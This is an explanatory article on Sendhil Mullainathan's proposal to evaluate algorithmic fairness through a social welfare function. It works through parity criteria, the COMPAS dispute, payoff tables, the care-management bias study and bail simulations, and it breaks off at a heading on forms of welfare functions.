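# Mullainathan's proposal to judge algorithmic fairness by a social welfare function

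## What Mullainathan proposed and the ideas it rests on

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people and what would make that treatment just. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use algorithms trained on past records to estimate who will repay a loan, do well in a job, fall seriously ill or commit another offence. Most researchers in the field start by choosing a statistic, such as the share of applicants who get accepted, and count an algorithm as fair when that statistic is equal across groups. This kind of definition is called a parity criterion.

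The economist Sendhil Mullainathan proposes that before judging an algorithm, people write down how its decisions benefit and harm each group, and how much each benefit and harm counts. Economists call such a statement a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes for a whole population by combining its members' gains and losses. On this view, the best algorithm is the one whose decisions score highest on that formula, and any concern for a disadvantaged group belongs in the formula from the start.

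### The talk, the joint papers and the lecture

Mullainathan gave an invited talk called "Algorithmic Fairness and the Social Welfare Function" at the 2018 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation. The ACM proceedings list the talk by title, and readers know its argument partly through a short summary. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) summarise an argument of Mullainathan's that very probably comes from the talk. By their account, he compares policies set by machine learning systems with policies set by a social planner, an imagined decision maker who wants to maximise the social welfare function. He predicts that systems with an explicit welfare function are less likely to produce biased outcomes and better at reducing social inequities. Hu and Chen give no evidence for or against this prediction.

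Mullainathan has written several papers on how to account for fairness when using algorithms, working with the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economists Jens Ludwig and Ashesh Rambachan. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argued against the common practice of hiding race from an algorithm. They argued that a preference for fairness can change how people use a prediction but should not change the prediction itself. In an example from college admissions, they found that including variables such as race could raise both equity and efficiency. Two years later, the same four stated the general principle in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020). They treat fairness as part of the planner's preferences, whereas computer scientists had mostly treated it as an extra constraint on the prediction function.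 The full mathematical model is in a working paper from the same year, *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020).

*Discrimination by Algorithm and People* (Mullainathan, 2019), a University of Chicago lecture given between these papers, is Mullainathan's plainest statement of the proposal in his own voice. His main example was pretrial release. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and by law the decision depends on the risk that the person will flee or, in some states, commit a crime. In the New York data that he and his colleagues used, judges released 74% of defendants, with a crime rate of 11.3%. A simulated algorithm that released the lowest-risk people first could hold crime at that level with about 40% fewer people in jail. But when the algorithm ranked people on risk alone, its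 decisions looked slightly more unequal by race than the judges' own.

Mullainathan thought it a logical error to hold that against the algorithm, since its designers had built it to predict crime and had given it no instructions about equity. When he and his colleagues added a requirement of equal release rates for all races, the gain barely changed. He concluded that equity "must be built in". That requirement is itself a parity criterion, so the lecture distinguishes welfare from parity less sharply than the joint papers do. This was also an easy case, because both goals could improve together. In response to an audience question, he discussed the harder case, where more equity means less of something else and people have to settle "How much equity? At what price?" He doubted that the institutions involved wanted to have that conversation.

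### Screening decisions

The proposal covers screening decisions. In these decisions, as Rambachan and colleagues define them, a decision maker selects one or more people from a larger pool based on a prediction about an outcome of interest that is not yet known, such as a worker's productivity or a borrower's repayment. Hiring, lending, college admission, medical testing and pretrial release are all examples.

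Mullainathan's proposal doesn't cover many complaints about algorithms. He gave the example of an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" whose results follow a racial pattern. The harm comes from how the results represent people, and nobody is being selected. He also excluded parole, despite its resemblance to pretrial release, because his method needs an objective that people can reduce to one measurable variable, and the chance of reoffending is only one small part of what a parole board should weigh.

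Rambachan and colleagues separate two parts of a screening decision that people often call "the algorithm" without distinguishing them. The prediction function turns a person's recorded characteristics into an estimate, and the decision rule turns estimates into decisions, for instance by admitting everyone above a cut-off score. The prediction function is learned from past data, which usually contain a measured outcome that may differ from the outcome of interest. For example, an employer who cares about productivity may have only performance reviews to learn from, and a biased manager may have written them. A policymaker can therefore intervene in how the estimates are produced or in how they are used to make decisions about people.

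The later arguments use an invented example in which two groups of 50 people apply for 50 places on a programme. Group A has ten people at each of five chances of success: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Group B has ten at each of 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35. These estimates are correct, and the value of a place equals its holder's chance of success. If the decision maker values a success in either group equally, the best plan is to admit the 50 people with the highest chances, which means everyone at 0.9, 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.65. Group A gets 30 places and group B gets 20. The expected number of successes is 24 in group A and 14 in group B, or 38 in total.

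### The parity criteria

Someone who sees only the 30 and the 20 may suspect unfairness, and the parity criteria express that suspicion precisely. Several of the standard definitions appear in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), where Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed two of them.

- **Demographic parity**, also called statistical parity, requires the decision maker to select the same share of each group.
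- **Equal opportunity** looks only at people who would succeed if selected, and requires the decision maker to select the same share of them in each group. In lending, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to.
- **Equalized odds** adds a matching requirement for people who would fail: the decision maker must select the same share of them, too, in each group.
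- **Calibration** concerns the scores. Among people with the same score, the same proportion must turn out to succeed in each group, so that a score of 0.7 means the same thing whoever holds it.

If everyone in the example got a place, 35 people in group A and 27.5 in group B would succeed on average. Those totals can be used to check each criterion against the plan that yields 38 successes.

| Criterion | Figure that must match | Group A | Group B |
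|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants selected | 60% | 40% |
| Equal opportunity | Share selected among those who would succeed | 69% | 51% |
| Equalized odds | The same share, plus the share selected among those who would fail | 69% and 40% | 51% and 27% |
| Calibration | Success rate among people with a given score | Equal to the score | Equal to the score |

The plan meets the calibration criterion but fails all the others, although nobody in the story has made a mistake or disliked group B. Mullainathan's approach needs a way to decide whether these failures count against the plan or against the criteria.

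Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity for two reasons. It lets a decision maker select qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages selected match. It also rules out a perfect predictor, one that selects exactly the people who would succeed, when success is more common in one group. Their own two criteria always allow a perfect predictor. But all three criteria depend only on the joint statistics of group, outcome and decision. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations which call for different intuitive judgments of fairness can produce identical statistics, so no test of this type can tell those situations apart.

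*Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (2024) points out that the usual definitions of fairness are statistical and give priority to a group identity fixed in advance. Neither feature requires anyone to ask how much a person benefits from getting a place. Kasy (2024) is harsher in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, arguing that most definitions of bias encode the interests of the decision maker because they define bias as a departure from profit maximisation. He wants researchers to study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare both between and within groups.

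### Why the criteria conflict

A dispute about a score used in American courts showed that the criteria could conflict. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, was biased against black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to be rated high-risk. Among those who did, black people were about half as likely to be rated low-risk. Critics answered with different statistics. Flores and colleagues showed that COMPAS was calibrated by race, and Northpointe, its developer, showed that it met predictive parity, meaning that the same share of high-risk people reoffended in each group.

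Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, went back to ProPublica's data on 6,150 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and explained the pattern with one equation:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders rated low-risk. In the data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which makes the first term 1.04 and 0.64 respectively. If PPV and the false negative rate are equal across groups, the false positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting the score can't remove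 this conflict while the two groups reoffend at different rates.

Mullainathan had helped to prove a similar result for scores in general. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) combines calibration with two conditions that generalise equal error rates: the average score must be the same in each group among people who have the predicted property, and also among people who lack it. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people with the property. They can hold approximately only if one of those two cases is close to true. In the running example, the base rates are 70% in group A and 55% in group B. People who would succeed have an average score of 0.73 in group A and 0.59 in group B, and people who would fail average 0.63 and 0.51.

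Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend a way of settling such conflicts. They noted that, outside the special cases, any set of risk scores can be criticised as biased on some natural ground, whether a computer or a judge produced it. A designer who has to pick a fairness criterion therefore needs a reason that the criteria themselves don't supply. Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, observed that the standard technique offers little help. Designers minimise prediction error subject to a fairness constraint, then report how much the constraint reduced accuracy or profit. This reduces the problem to a trade-off between accuracy and "fairness" and leaves out the many people whose interests are at stake.

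### What earlier work left out

Rambachan and colleagues think the trouble began earlier, with how researchers framed the question. They see algorithmic bias as a policy problem, and they list three elements that economists expect in any policy analysis but that most work on algorithmic fairness lacked.

One part of Mullainathan's proposal is a social welfare function, a statement of what society wants. Researchers had usually defined fairness as a property of the algorithm and imposed it during training, rather than deriving it from the results of the decisions. The working paper gives two objections to this approach. The popular definitions contradict one another, and a prediction function that satisfies one of them can still lead to unequal results later. The paper argues that if people care about those results, it is cleaner to write that concern down directly.

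The full set of policy tools was also missing. Decisions can satisfy a criterion by falling evenly across groups even if every available decision is a bad one. Constraining the algorithm is only one way a government can respond to a disparity, and often the wrong one. Rambachan and colleagues split a gap in predictions between men and women into three parts, which come from a real difference in the outcome of interest, errors in measuring that outcome, and errors in estimation. Better data or a better measure can shrink the last two. The first reflects conditions in society before anyone applied, and only policy that addresses those conditions will change it. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field's hidden assumptions, makes a related point about pretrial release. The literature tends to reduce the choice to release or detain,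 when a court could also send text-message reminders of court dates or pay for transport and childcare.

Whoever designs an algorithm may not share society's aims. A firm may want profit where society wants health, and some employers may want to discriminate. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the designer's aims matched society's. The working paper presents its treatment of these incentives as its main addition to the welfare-based work already under way in computer science, which it describes as concentrating on a benevolent planner in full control.

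The charge of missing preferences does not apply to that earlier welfare-based work, as Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge. They cite Hu and Chen, and also Heidari and colleagues. Heidari and colleagues keep predictive accuracy as the goal but require average utility to stay above a minimum. Mullainathan and his co-authors, by contrast, describe a planner who values accuracy only as a means to welfare.

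### The welfare function

In its general form, a social welfare function is a weighted sum of each person's utility, or well-being. Each person's welfare weight determines how much one unit of benefit to them counts. Hu and Chen give the two classic settings of these weights. Equal weights produce the function named after Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, in which an extra unit of well-being counts the same whoever receives it. Placing all the weight on whoever is worst off produces the function named after the philosopher John Rawls.

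Mullainathan and his three co-authors have used two versions suited to screening. In the 2018 version, as their working paper describes it, welfare depends on the average outcome of the people admitted and on the fraction of them who come from the disadvantaged group. The 2020 version is a single sum:

W = Σ ψ(g) × θ(g, w) × t(g, w) × P(g, w)

The sum runs over every combination of a group g and a set of recorded characteristics w, such as the contents of a résumé. The terms are:

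- ψ(g), the welfare weight on group g, which is zero or more;
- θ(g, w), the expected outcome of interest for people in that group with those characteristics;
- t(g, w), the chance, between 0 and 1, that the decision maker selects such a person;
- P(g, w), the share of the whole population that they make up.

The planner chooses only t, the decision rule, and must respect a capacity limit:

Σ t(g, w) × P(g, w) ≤ C

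where C is the fraction of the population for whom there is room.

The running example has ten combinations, each with a population share of 0.1, and C is 0.5. With both weights set at 1, the plan described earlier gives W = 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.75 + 0.7 + 0.65) = 0.38, or 38 successes per hundred applicants. No other use of the 50 places gives a higher W, since any swap would replace someone whose chance of success is 0.65 or above with someone whose chance is 0.6 or below.

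W rises when the people selected have better expected outcomes, which reflects a concern for efficiency. If the planner gives group B a higher weight than group A, a success in group B adds more to W, which reflects a concern for equity. In the hiring example that Rambachan and colleagues use, the planner gives extra weight to output from Black workers because members of the disadvantaged group may already be worse off, through discrimination that the model leaves out or through existing inequality. Rambachan and colleagues also suggest reading the outcome of interest as the change in a person's well-being from being admitted. This matters because people the programme turns away add nothing to the sum, so the formula includes the harm of rejection only if the designer has already counted it as part of the value of admission.

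The 2018 function let a planner value a mixed intake for its own sake, but the 2020 function counts an extra place for group B only through the expected success of the person who fills it. If a university values a varied student body regardless of the admitted students' grades, the 2020 function has no term for that unless the university redefines the outcome of interest to include it.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in slides for *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, compare their procedure to the theory of optimal taxation. An economist in that tradition starts with a social welfare function, which specifies how much an extra pound is worth in the hands of a poor person and of a rich one, and then works out the best tax schedule given how people respond to taxes. Features of the schedule, such as whether everybody pays the same rate, are results of this calculation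 rather than requirements set at the start. The four researchers want to derive the features of algorithms in the same way, including whether an algorithm should see a person's race. Their best-known result of this type, which they call equity irrelevance, is that a planner's concern for equity changes the decision rule but not the prediction function.

The analogy brings with it a problem that tax theorists know well, which is that the weights have to be chosen outside the model. Rambachan and colleagues take them as given, so a planner can't use the model to decide whether a success in group B should count 1.1 times as much as one in group A, or twice as much. A defender of parity criteria might say that this replaces a visible argument about definitions with a hidden one about numbers.

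Hu and Chen offer part of a reply by working backwards from a set of decisions to the welfare weights that would make those decisions the best ones. They prove that such weights exist for the output of any classifier trained to minimise error, with or without a fairness constraint. Their earlier paper uses lending as an example. If an extra sum of money does more for a poor person than for a rich one, a lender who gives loans to richer applicants with good scores is acting like a planner who places extra weight on the rich. On this account, a designer who adopts a parity criterion also takes an unstated position on how much different people's gains count.

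Hu and Chen, however, do not follow Mullainathan completely. They keep the welfare analysis separate from the classifier's training, and say they do so to highlight the aspects of fairness that are not about welfare.

The formula makes other assumptions besides the weights. Mitchell and colleagues list three assumptions behind the usual ways of scoring predictive models, and the 2020 function inherits most of them. It adds up decisions one at a time, which resembles utilitarianism and ignores cases where one decision affects another person's outcome. If a bank refuses a loan to one member of a family, for example, another member may find it harder to repay theirs. The function also evaluates all decisions at once, so it does not account for people changing their behaviour in response to the rule. The usual measures also treat everyone alike, as though a refused loan for education did the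 same harm as a refused loan for a holiday home. The welfare function improves on this because its weights can differ between groups and, according to the 2020 paper, can also depend on other recorded characteristics.

The largest assumption is that society agrees on the outcome of interest. Rambachan and colleagues call this assumption important and leave it for future research. Including θ in the formula presupposes that people know what makes a good employee, or whether a criminal sentence should depend on anything besides the risk of another crime.

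## Listing who gains and who loses, and choosing the outcome to measure

The welfare function has a single term, θ, for what society can expect from selecting a person. To estimate θ, one must first list what each decision could do to everyone it affects. The usual tool is a payoff table, with one row for each combination of a decision and a true outcome. If both are yes-or-no, the table has four rows. Mitchell and colleagues describe these as four utilities, one each for true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives.

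### Building a payoff table

In pretrial release, the gains and losses fall on different people, so the table needs a column for each of them. Mullainathan said in his 2019 lecture that in most places a defendant in jail waits two to three months on average for trial, and that even a week is usually enough to lose a job. But if a judge releases someone who then commits a murder or a rape, he said, the victim suffers a harm that the court could have prevented.

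| Decision, and what the defendant would do if free | Defendant | Court and county | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, no crime | Keeps job and freedom | No jail costs | Family keeps an earner or carer |
| Release, crime | Keeps freedom until the next arrest | No jail costs at first, then a new case | Victim suffers harm |
| Jail, would have committed no crime | Loses freedom and perhaps job | Pays for jail | Family loses an earner or carer |
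| Jail, would have committed a crime | Loses freedom and perhaps job | Pays for jail | Potential victim escapes harm, family loses an earner or carer |

To get a rule from the table, the planner has to put the entries into a common unit. Suppose that when someone is jailed, the defendant and their family lose 4 units and the county loses 1, and that the victim of a crime loses 25. Release then avoids a certain loss of 5 units but adds an average loss of 25 × r, where r is the chance of a crime. Release is the better choice whenever r is below 5/25, or 20%. If an analyst leaves out the defendant and the family, the avoided loss falls to 1 unit and the cut-off falls to 4%, so the planner jails far more people on the same predictions.

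Medicine has real cut-offs of this kind. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) discuss screening for type 2 diabetes. A test costs money and may cost the patient a day's pay, while an early diagnosis lets the patient manage the disease. They use an earlier finding that patients typically benefit from a test if their risk of diabetes is above 1.5%. That cut-off implies that the benefit of testing one person who has diabetes is about 66 times the harm of testing one healthy person.

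Nobody has to ration diabetes tests, so who should get one depends only on the cut-off. When places are limited, as in the running example, the planner takes people in order of their chance of success until the places run out. If the payoffs are the same for everyone, changing them affects how many people are worth admitting but not their order, which changes only when the payoffs differ from person to person.

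### What the usual tables assume

A four-row table rests on the same three assumptions as standard measures of predictive performance: a decision about one person doesn't affect another, an error harms everyone equally, and timing doesn't matter.

Statisticians call the first assumption "no interference". It fails if, for example, two people plan a burglary together and jailing one stops both. A table with one defendant per row can't represent that effect.

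The assumption of equal losses is easier to drop, since a planner can draw up separate tables for people in different situations. But this can have awkward results. A defendant with a steady job loses more wages from a month in jail than one already out of work, so a court that counted lost wages accurately would release employed people at higher levels of risk than unemployed people. The planner then has to decide whether lost wages are the right measure of what jail does to a person, which is again a choice of outcome.

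Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Bernard Harcourt showing that prediction-based decisions can reduce social welfare if people change their behaviour in response. Some effects take years to appear. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, give the example of a single parent who wins a scholarship, cuts her hours at work, studies more, gets better grades and has a better chance of getting into law school. A table that stopped at first-year grades would understate how much the scholarship helped her. Kusner and Loftus recommend tracing such chains with causal models, which are diagrams of what influences what.

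### Omitted payoffs

Even a careful table may leave out something that matters. Omitted payoff bias occurs when researchers judge decisions by one measured outcome although the decision maker had reason to care about others too. In Mitchell and colleagues' examples, a judge may consider a defendant's well-being or whether someone depends on the defendant for care, and a university may want more from its students than a high grade average.

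It is hard to compare people with algorithms when the people weigh outcomes that the analyst doesn't measure. Suppose a judge releases a mother with a 25% risk of reoffending because her children would otherwise go into care. An analyst who records only crimes will count that as a mistake, and an algorithm that jails her will score better than the judge. The judge may have been right, but crime figures alone can't show whether that is so, because they leave out the effect on the children.

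People often forget the rows for rejection. Designers usually predict the outcome of one decision, such as crime if a defendant is released, and assume they know the outcome of the other. In the running example, the formula gave no value to what happens to rejected applicants. Suppose half of the group A applicants who would succeed on the programme would do equally well elsewhere if rejected, while nobody in group B has an alternative. A place for someone in group A with a 0.9 chance of success then adds only 0.45 successes, because the other 0.45 would have happened anyway.

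The best plan now gives 10 places to group A and 40 to group B, which adds 28.5 successes that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The original plan, with 30 places for group A and 20 for group B, adds only 26. The planner still counts a success the same in either group. The best plan changes only because the planner now considers what happens to the people who are turned away.

### Measured outcomes and the outcome of interest

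Once people have agreed on what they care about, they need a variable that records it. In his lecture, Mullainathan warned that an algorithm can predict only the exact variable its designers give it. No dataset has a column containing health itself, so saying that an algorithm "predicts health" doesn't identify the variable, and neither does calling it a "hiring algorithm". He thought anyone describing an algorithm should start by naming the variable it predicts.

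Mullainathan's example was a recruitment tool that Amazon built and then dropped after finding it was biased against women. Going by news reports, he believed the tool predicted what human recruiters would do with a résumé rather than how well the applicant would work. An algorithm built that way will repeat whatever biases the recruiters had. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023), which Mullainathan co-wrote, finds the same gap in recommender systems. These systems predict what people will click on, but their designers hope to learn what people prefer, and people often click without thinking.

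Rambachan and colleagues write the measured outcome as the outcome of interest plus a measurement error. The error is a problem when it is larger for one group. If it affects everyone equally, it may leave the ranking of applicants unchanged.

In the running example, suppose past records include every success in group A but omit one in five of group B's. An algorithm trained on those records will estimate group B's chances as 0.60, 0.52, 0.44, 0.36 and 0.28, when the true figures run from 0.75 down to 0.35. Choosing the 50 people with the highest estimates now gives 40 places to group A and only 10 to group B, half as many as before. The expected number of true successes falls only from 38 to 37.5, so someone checking the overall success rate would hardly notice a problem.

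### The care-management algorithm

Something very similar happened in American health care. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers, Mullainathan and a fourth colleague studied a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

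Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs and scores of the one they studied, the outcome it predicted, and patients' later medical records. Their data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients in primary care at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

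The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so the scores were fair by the standard of calibration.

The scores were not calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more anaemia than white patients with the same score. The health system spent $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost was bound to understate how ill Black patients were. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues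 point to other barriers, such as transport, childcare, work, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

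That figure is larger than a hospital could expect from retraining the algorithm, because the swap used patients' recorded illnesses, which a new algorithm would have to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues tested retraining separately. They trained three models in the same way, again without race. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3% for risk.

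| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. It also selected patients with about 40% more of the chronic conditions, and did almost as well at identifying avoidable costs, which the programmes are supposed to reduce. So even a hospital with no preference for racial equity could have chosen to predict illness. Doctors could override the scores, but they had corrected only a small part of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random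 among those with similar scores.

The researchers then contacted the company that made the algorithm, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They planned to include further improvements in a later version. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study, the researchers also offered free help to remove bias from other health care algorithms.

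Rambachan and colleagues offer two explanations for why the company chose cost. Health has no single obvious measure, so developers may have used cost because the data were convenient. Or cost may be what hospitals and insurers care about, in which case the algorithm was working as they intended. Mullainathan took the company's cooperation as evidence that misunderstanding was a big part of the reason. That is reasonable, but it's only one company, and the corrected target still included cost. If the second explanation is right elsewhere, pointing out the error won't be enough, and the problem becomes one of regulation.

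The study also measures illness rather than benefit. A planner wants to know how much each patient would gain from the programme, which means comparing the patient's health with and without it. Health systems avoid this difficult causal question by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues work within that assumption without testing it. The number of chronic conditions is a closer measure of benefit than medical spending, but the programme may not be able to help some very sick patients.

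Chohlas-Wood and colleagues later found the same kind of error in predictions of diabetes, which they could check against blood tests. They used a national health survey in which all participants took a blood test and reported whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes. They trained a model to predict the doctor's diagnosis. Its scores underestimated the true risk in every group, and the error was worst for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably in part because they have less access to doctors. This model did use race and ethnicity, so giving an algorithm that information does not fix a biased outcome variable.

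### Absolute effects before relative effects

The care-management study compared patients from two groups who had the same score. Mullainathan thinks people often compare groups too soon. He thinks they should first ask how much a policy helps or harms each group in total, which he calls its absolute impact, and then how the groups compare, which is its relative impact.

Mullainathan's evidence is the New York bail study, in which the simulated algorithm matched the judges' crime rate with about 40% fewer people in jail. If the algorithm instead released as many defendants as the judges did, crime would fall by about a quarter, from 11.3% to roughly 8.5%. The simulation produced a curve showing the crime rate at every possible release rate. Mullainathan said that choosing a point on the curve was a moral decision that the algorithm couldn't make.

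Because this comparison keeps the amount of crime the same and jails fewer people, the payoff table doesn't need to specify how much worse a crime is than a stay in jail. The result is an improvement whether a crime is 5 times as bad, 50 times as bad or any other multiple, provided that crime and jail are the only things that matter. Some individuals would still be worse off, because the algorithm would jail some people whom the judges let go.

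Mullainathan pointed out that about 85% of the people held at Rikers Island, New York's main jail complex, are Black, Hispanic or from other minorities, so any large cut in the jail population would mostly benefit minorities. He made a similar point about credit scoring. It has greatly increased access to credit, including for people who previously had none, though people often criticise how it affects some groups relative to others.

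When the algorithm released the same share of defendants as the judges, it detained about 32.4% of Black defendants, while the judges detained about 31%. (Mullainathan didn't specify the group, but judges detained only 26% of defendants overall, so the figures must be for Black defendants.) The algorithm therefore did slightly worse on the relative measure. But if the city used it to jail 40% fewer people and the reduction were proportional across racial groups, the detention rate for Black defendants would fall from 31% to about 19%, a gain much larger than the 1.4-point loss.

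The argument depends on what the city does with the better predictions. If it keeps the jails as full as before and uses the predictions only to reduce crime, Black defendants get none of the absolute gain that Mullainathan describes and are left with the 1.4-point loss. Some Black residents would still gain by avoiding crimes they might otherwise have suffered, but the table lists them separately from defendants. "Absolute effects first" is therefore good advice about what to calculate, but it doesn't guarantee that the effects on a disadvantaged group will be good.

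In this case the city wouldn't have to accept the relative loss either, because requiring equal release rates barely changed the gain. At the judges' overall release rate, that requirement would lower the detention rate for Black defendants from 31% to about 26%. Mullainathan's explanation is that the existing system jails many low-risk people from minority groups, so releasing them adds little risk.

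### Limits of the bail simulation

All these results come from a simulation, and its weakest point is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Mullainathan named this, which researchers call the selective labels problem, as one of the major statistical problems the study had to solve. Mitchell and colleagues describe two common responses. An analyst can apply a model trained on released defendants to everyone, but it may work badly for types of people whom judges never release. Or the analyst can assume that everyone of those types would have committed a crime if released. They consider such assumptions convenient but unlikely to hold. If judges notice signs of danger that the records don't contain, the people they jailed will be riskier than they look on paper, and a simulation that ignores this will overstate the gains.

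Selective data can favour a disadvantaged group. Rambachan and colleagues consider judges who discriminate by releasing Black defendants only when their risk is especially low. The Black defendants in the data will then be safer on average than the white ones, and an algorithm trained on those data will learn to rate Black defendants more favourably. This effect can grow as the judges discriminate more.

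This helps only if the outcome is recorded fairly. Pretrial data usually measure crime by arrests. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person who has committed the same offence, the data will make Black defendants look more dangerous than they are. The algorithm will repeat that error, just as the health algorithm repeated the error in costs. Cutting the number of people in jail would still help Black defendants, but the ranking used to decide who stays there would be wrong.

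Results in practice may also differ from results on paper. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) examined the justice system's use of algorithms and concluded that they had often helped less than people expected and that many had done harm. Both researchers worked on the bail study, so their conclusion significantly qualifies its promise.

Other evidence suggests that judges make errors worth correcting. Rambachan later examined 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, Courthouse News reported in *Can Algorithms Help Judges Make Decisions*. But he stressed that replacing judges with an algorithm would not necessarily be better, because whether it is depends on the goals of the justice system.

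### When people disagree about the outcome

Rambachan and colleagues' theory assumes agreement on the outcome, but they question whether that agreement exists even for pretrial release. They cite the care-management case as an example of how disagreement over the outcome can produce large racial disparities.

Ignoring the disagreement changes the conclusion in the case of parole. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* studies the New York State Parole Board, using machine learning to predict arrests within three years of release. The researchers ranked prisoners by predicted risk, compared the board's decisions with decisions based on that ranking, and called the difference a loss of social welfare. That description is correct if the only purpose of parole is to prevent crime, an assumption Mullainathan rejected when he excluded parole from his method. Someone who thinks the board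 should also consider the seriousness of the original crime would say that some of the measured loss came from the board correctly doing so.

The method can still be useful when people disagree about which outcome to measure. Suppose that, in the running example, one person wants to maximise successes on the programme and another wants to maximise successes that wouldn't have happened anyway. Their best plans are the two described earlier, with 20 and 40 places for group B. Both plans admit the same 30 people and reject the same 30, so they differ only on the remaining 40 applicants. Similarly, an employer with two definitions of a good employee, such as one who sells the most and one who stays the longest, could train a model for each to see which applicants both sides would hire. This works only with reasonably good data on both outcomes, and performance ratings from a biased supervisor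 would distort the result whichever side used them.

The two sides could also combine their outcomes, as the health algorithm's developer did with health and cost. But they would then have to agree on how much each outcome should count, which may be no easier than agreeing on a single one.

Even people who agree on which outcome to measure may want different policies. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how an imaginary city should spend a limited budget on free rides to court, which help people avoid arrest for missing a hearing. Half of the residents were Black, and they lived further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. The plan that got the most people to court produced 730 extra appearances and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Splitting the rides equally between Black residents and everyone else produced 710. Only 19% of respondents chose the plan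 with the most appearances. The equal split was the most popular choice, and many others wanted to give Black residents more than half of the rides.

Kusner and Loftus suggest consulting the people an algorithm will affect, because they're best placed to advise on difficult ethical questions. Consulting them may reveal harms that a designer would have left out of the table, such as the cost of childcare during a court hearing, but it may also reveal that they disagree about what they want.

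Mullainathan sees a broader difficulty in requiring a written objective, as algorithms do, because human institutions benefit from being vague about their aims. He compared this to health and safety regulation, where officials have to put a price on human life and nobody likes doing it. One argument for a written objective is that a judge who quietly gives no weight to a defendant's job is also making a choice, which is harder to challenge because it is unstated. But vagueness can help people cooperate. Three judges may agree that an offender deserves two years in prison even though one wants to deter others, another to keep the offender off the streets and the third to punish the crime. They might never agree on a sentence if they first had to agree on an outcome.

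The judge who wants to punish also raises a problem that better data can't solve. A planner can try to predict deterrence and public safety because they are future results. But if the right sentence depends on what the offender has already done, θ has no future outcome to measure.

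## Choosing how to add up gains and losses across groups

People who agree on an outcome still have to decide how to combine it across everyone affected. In the running example, the plan with the most successes produces 24 in group A and 14 in group B. Another plan, with 22 places for group A and 28 for group B, produces 18.4 successes in each group, which is 1.2 fewer in total. Both plans use the same predictions and outcome, so which one is better depends on the form of the social welfare function.

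### The main forms and their axioms

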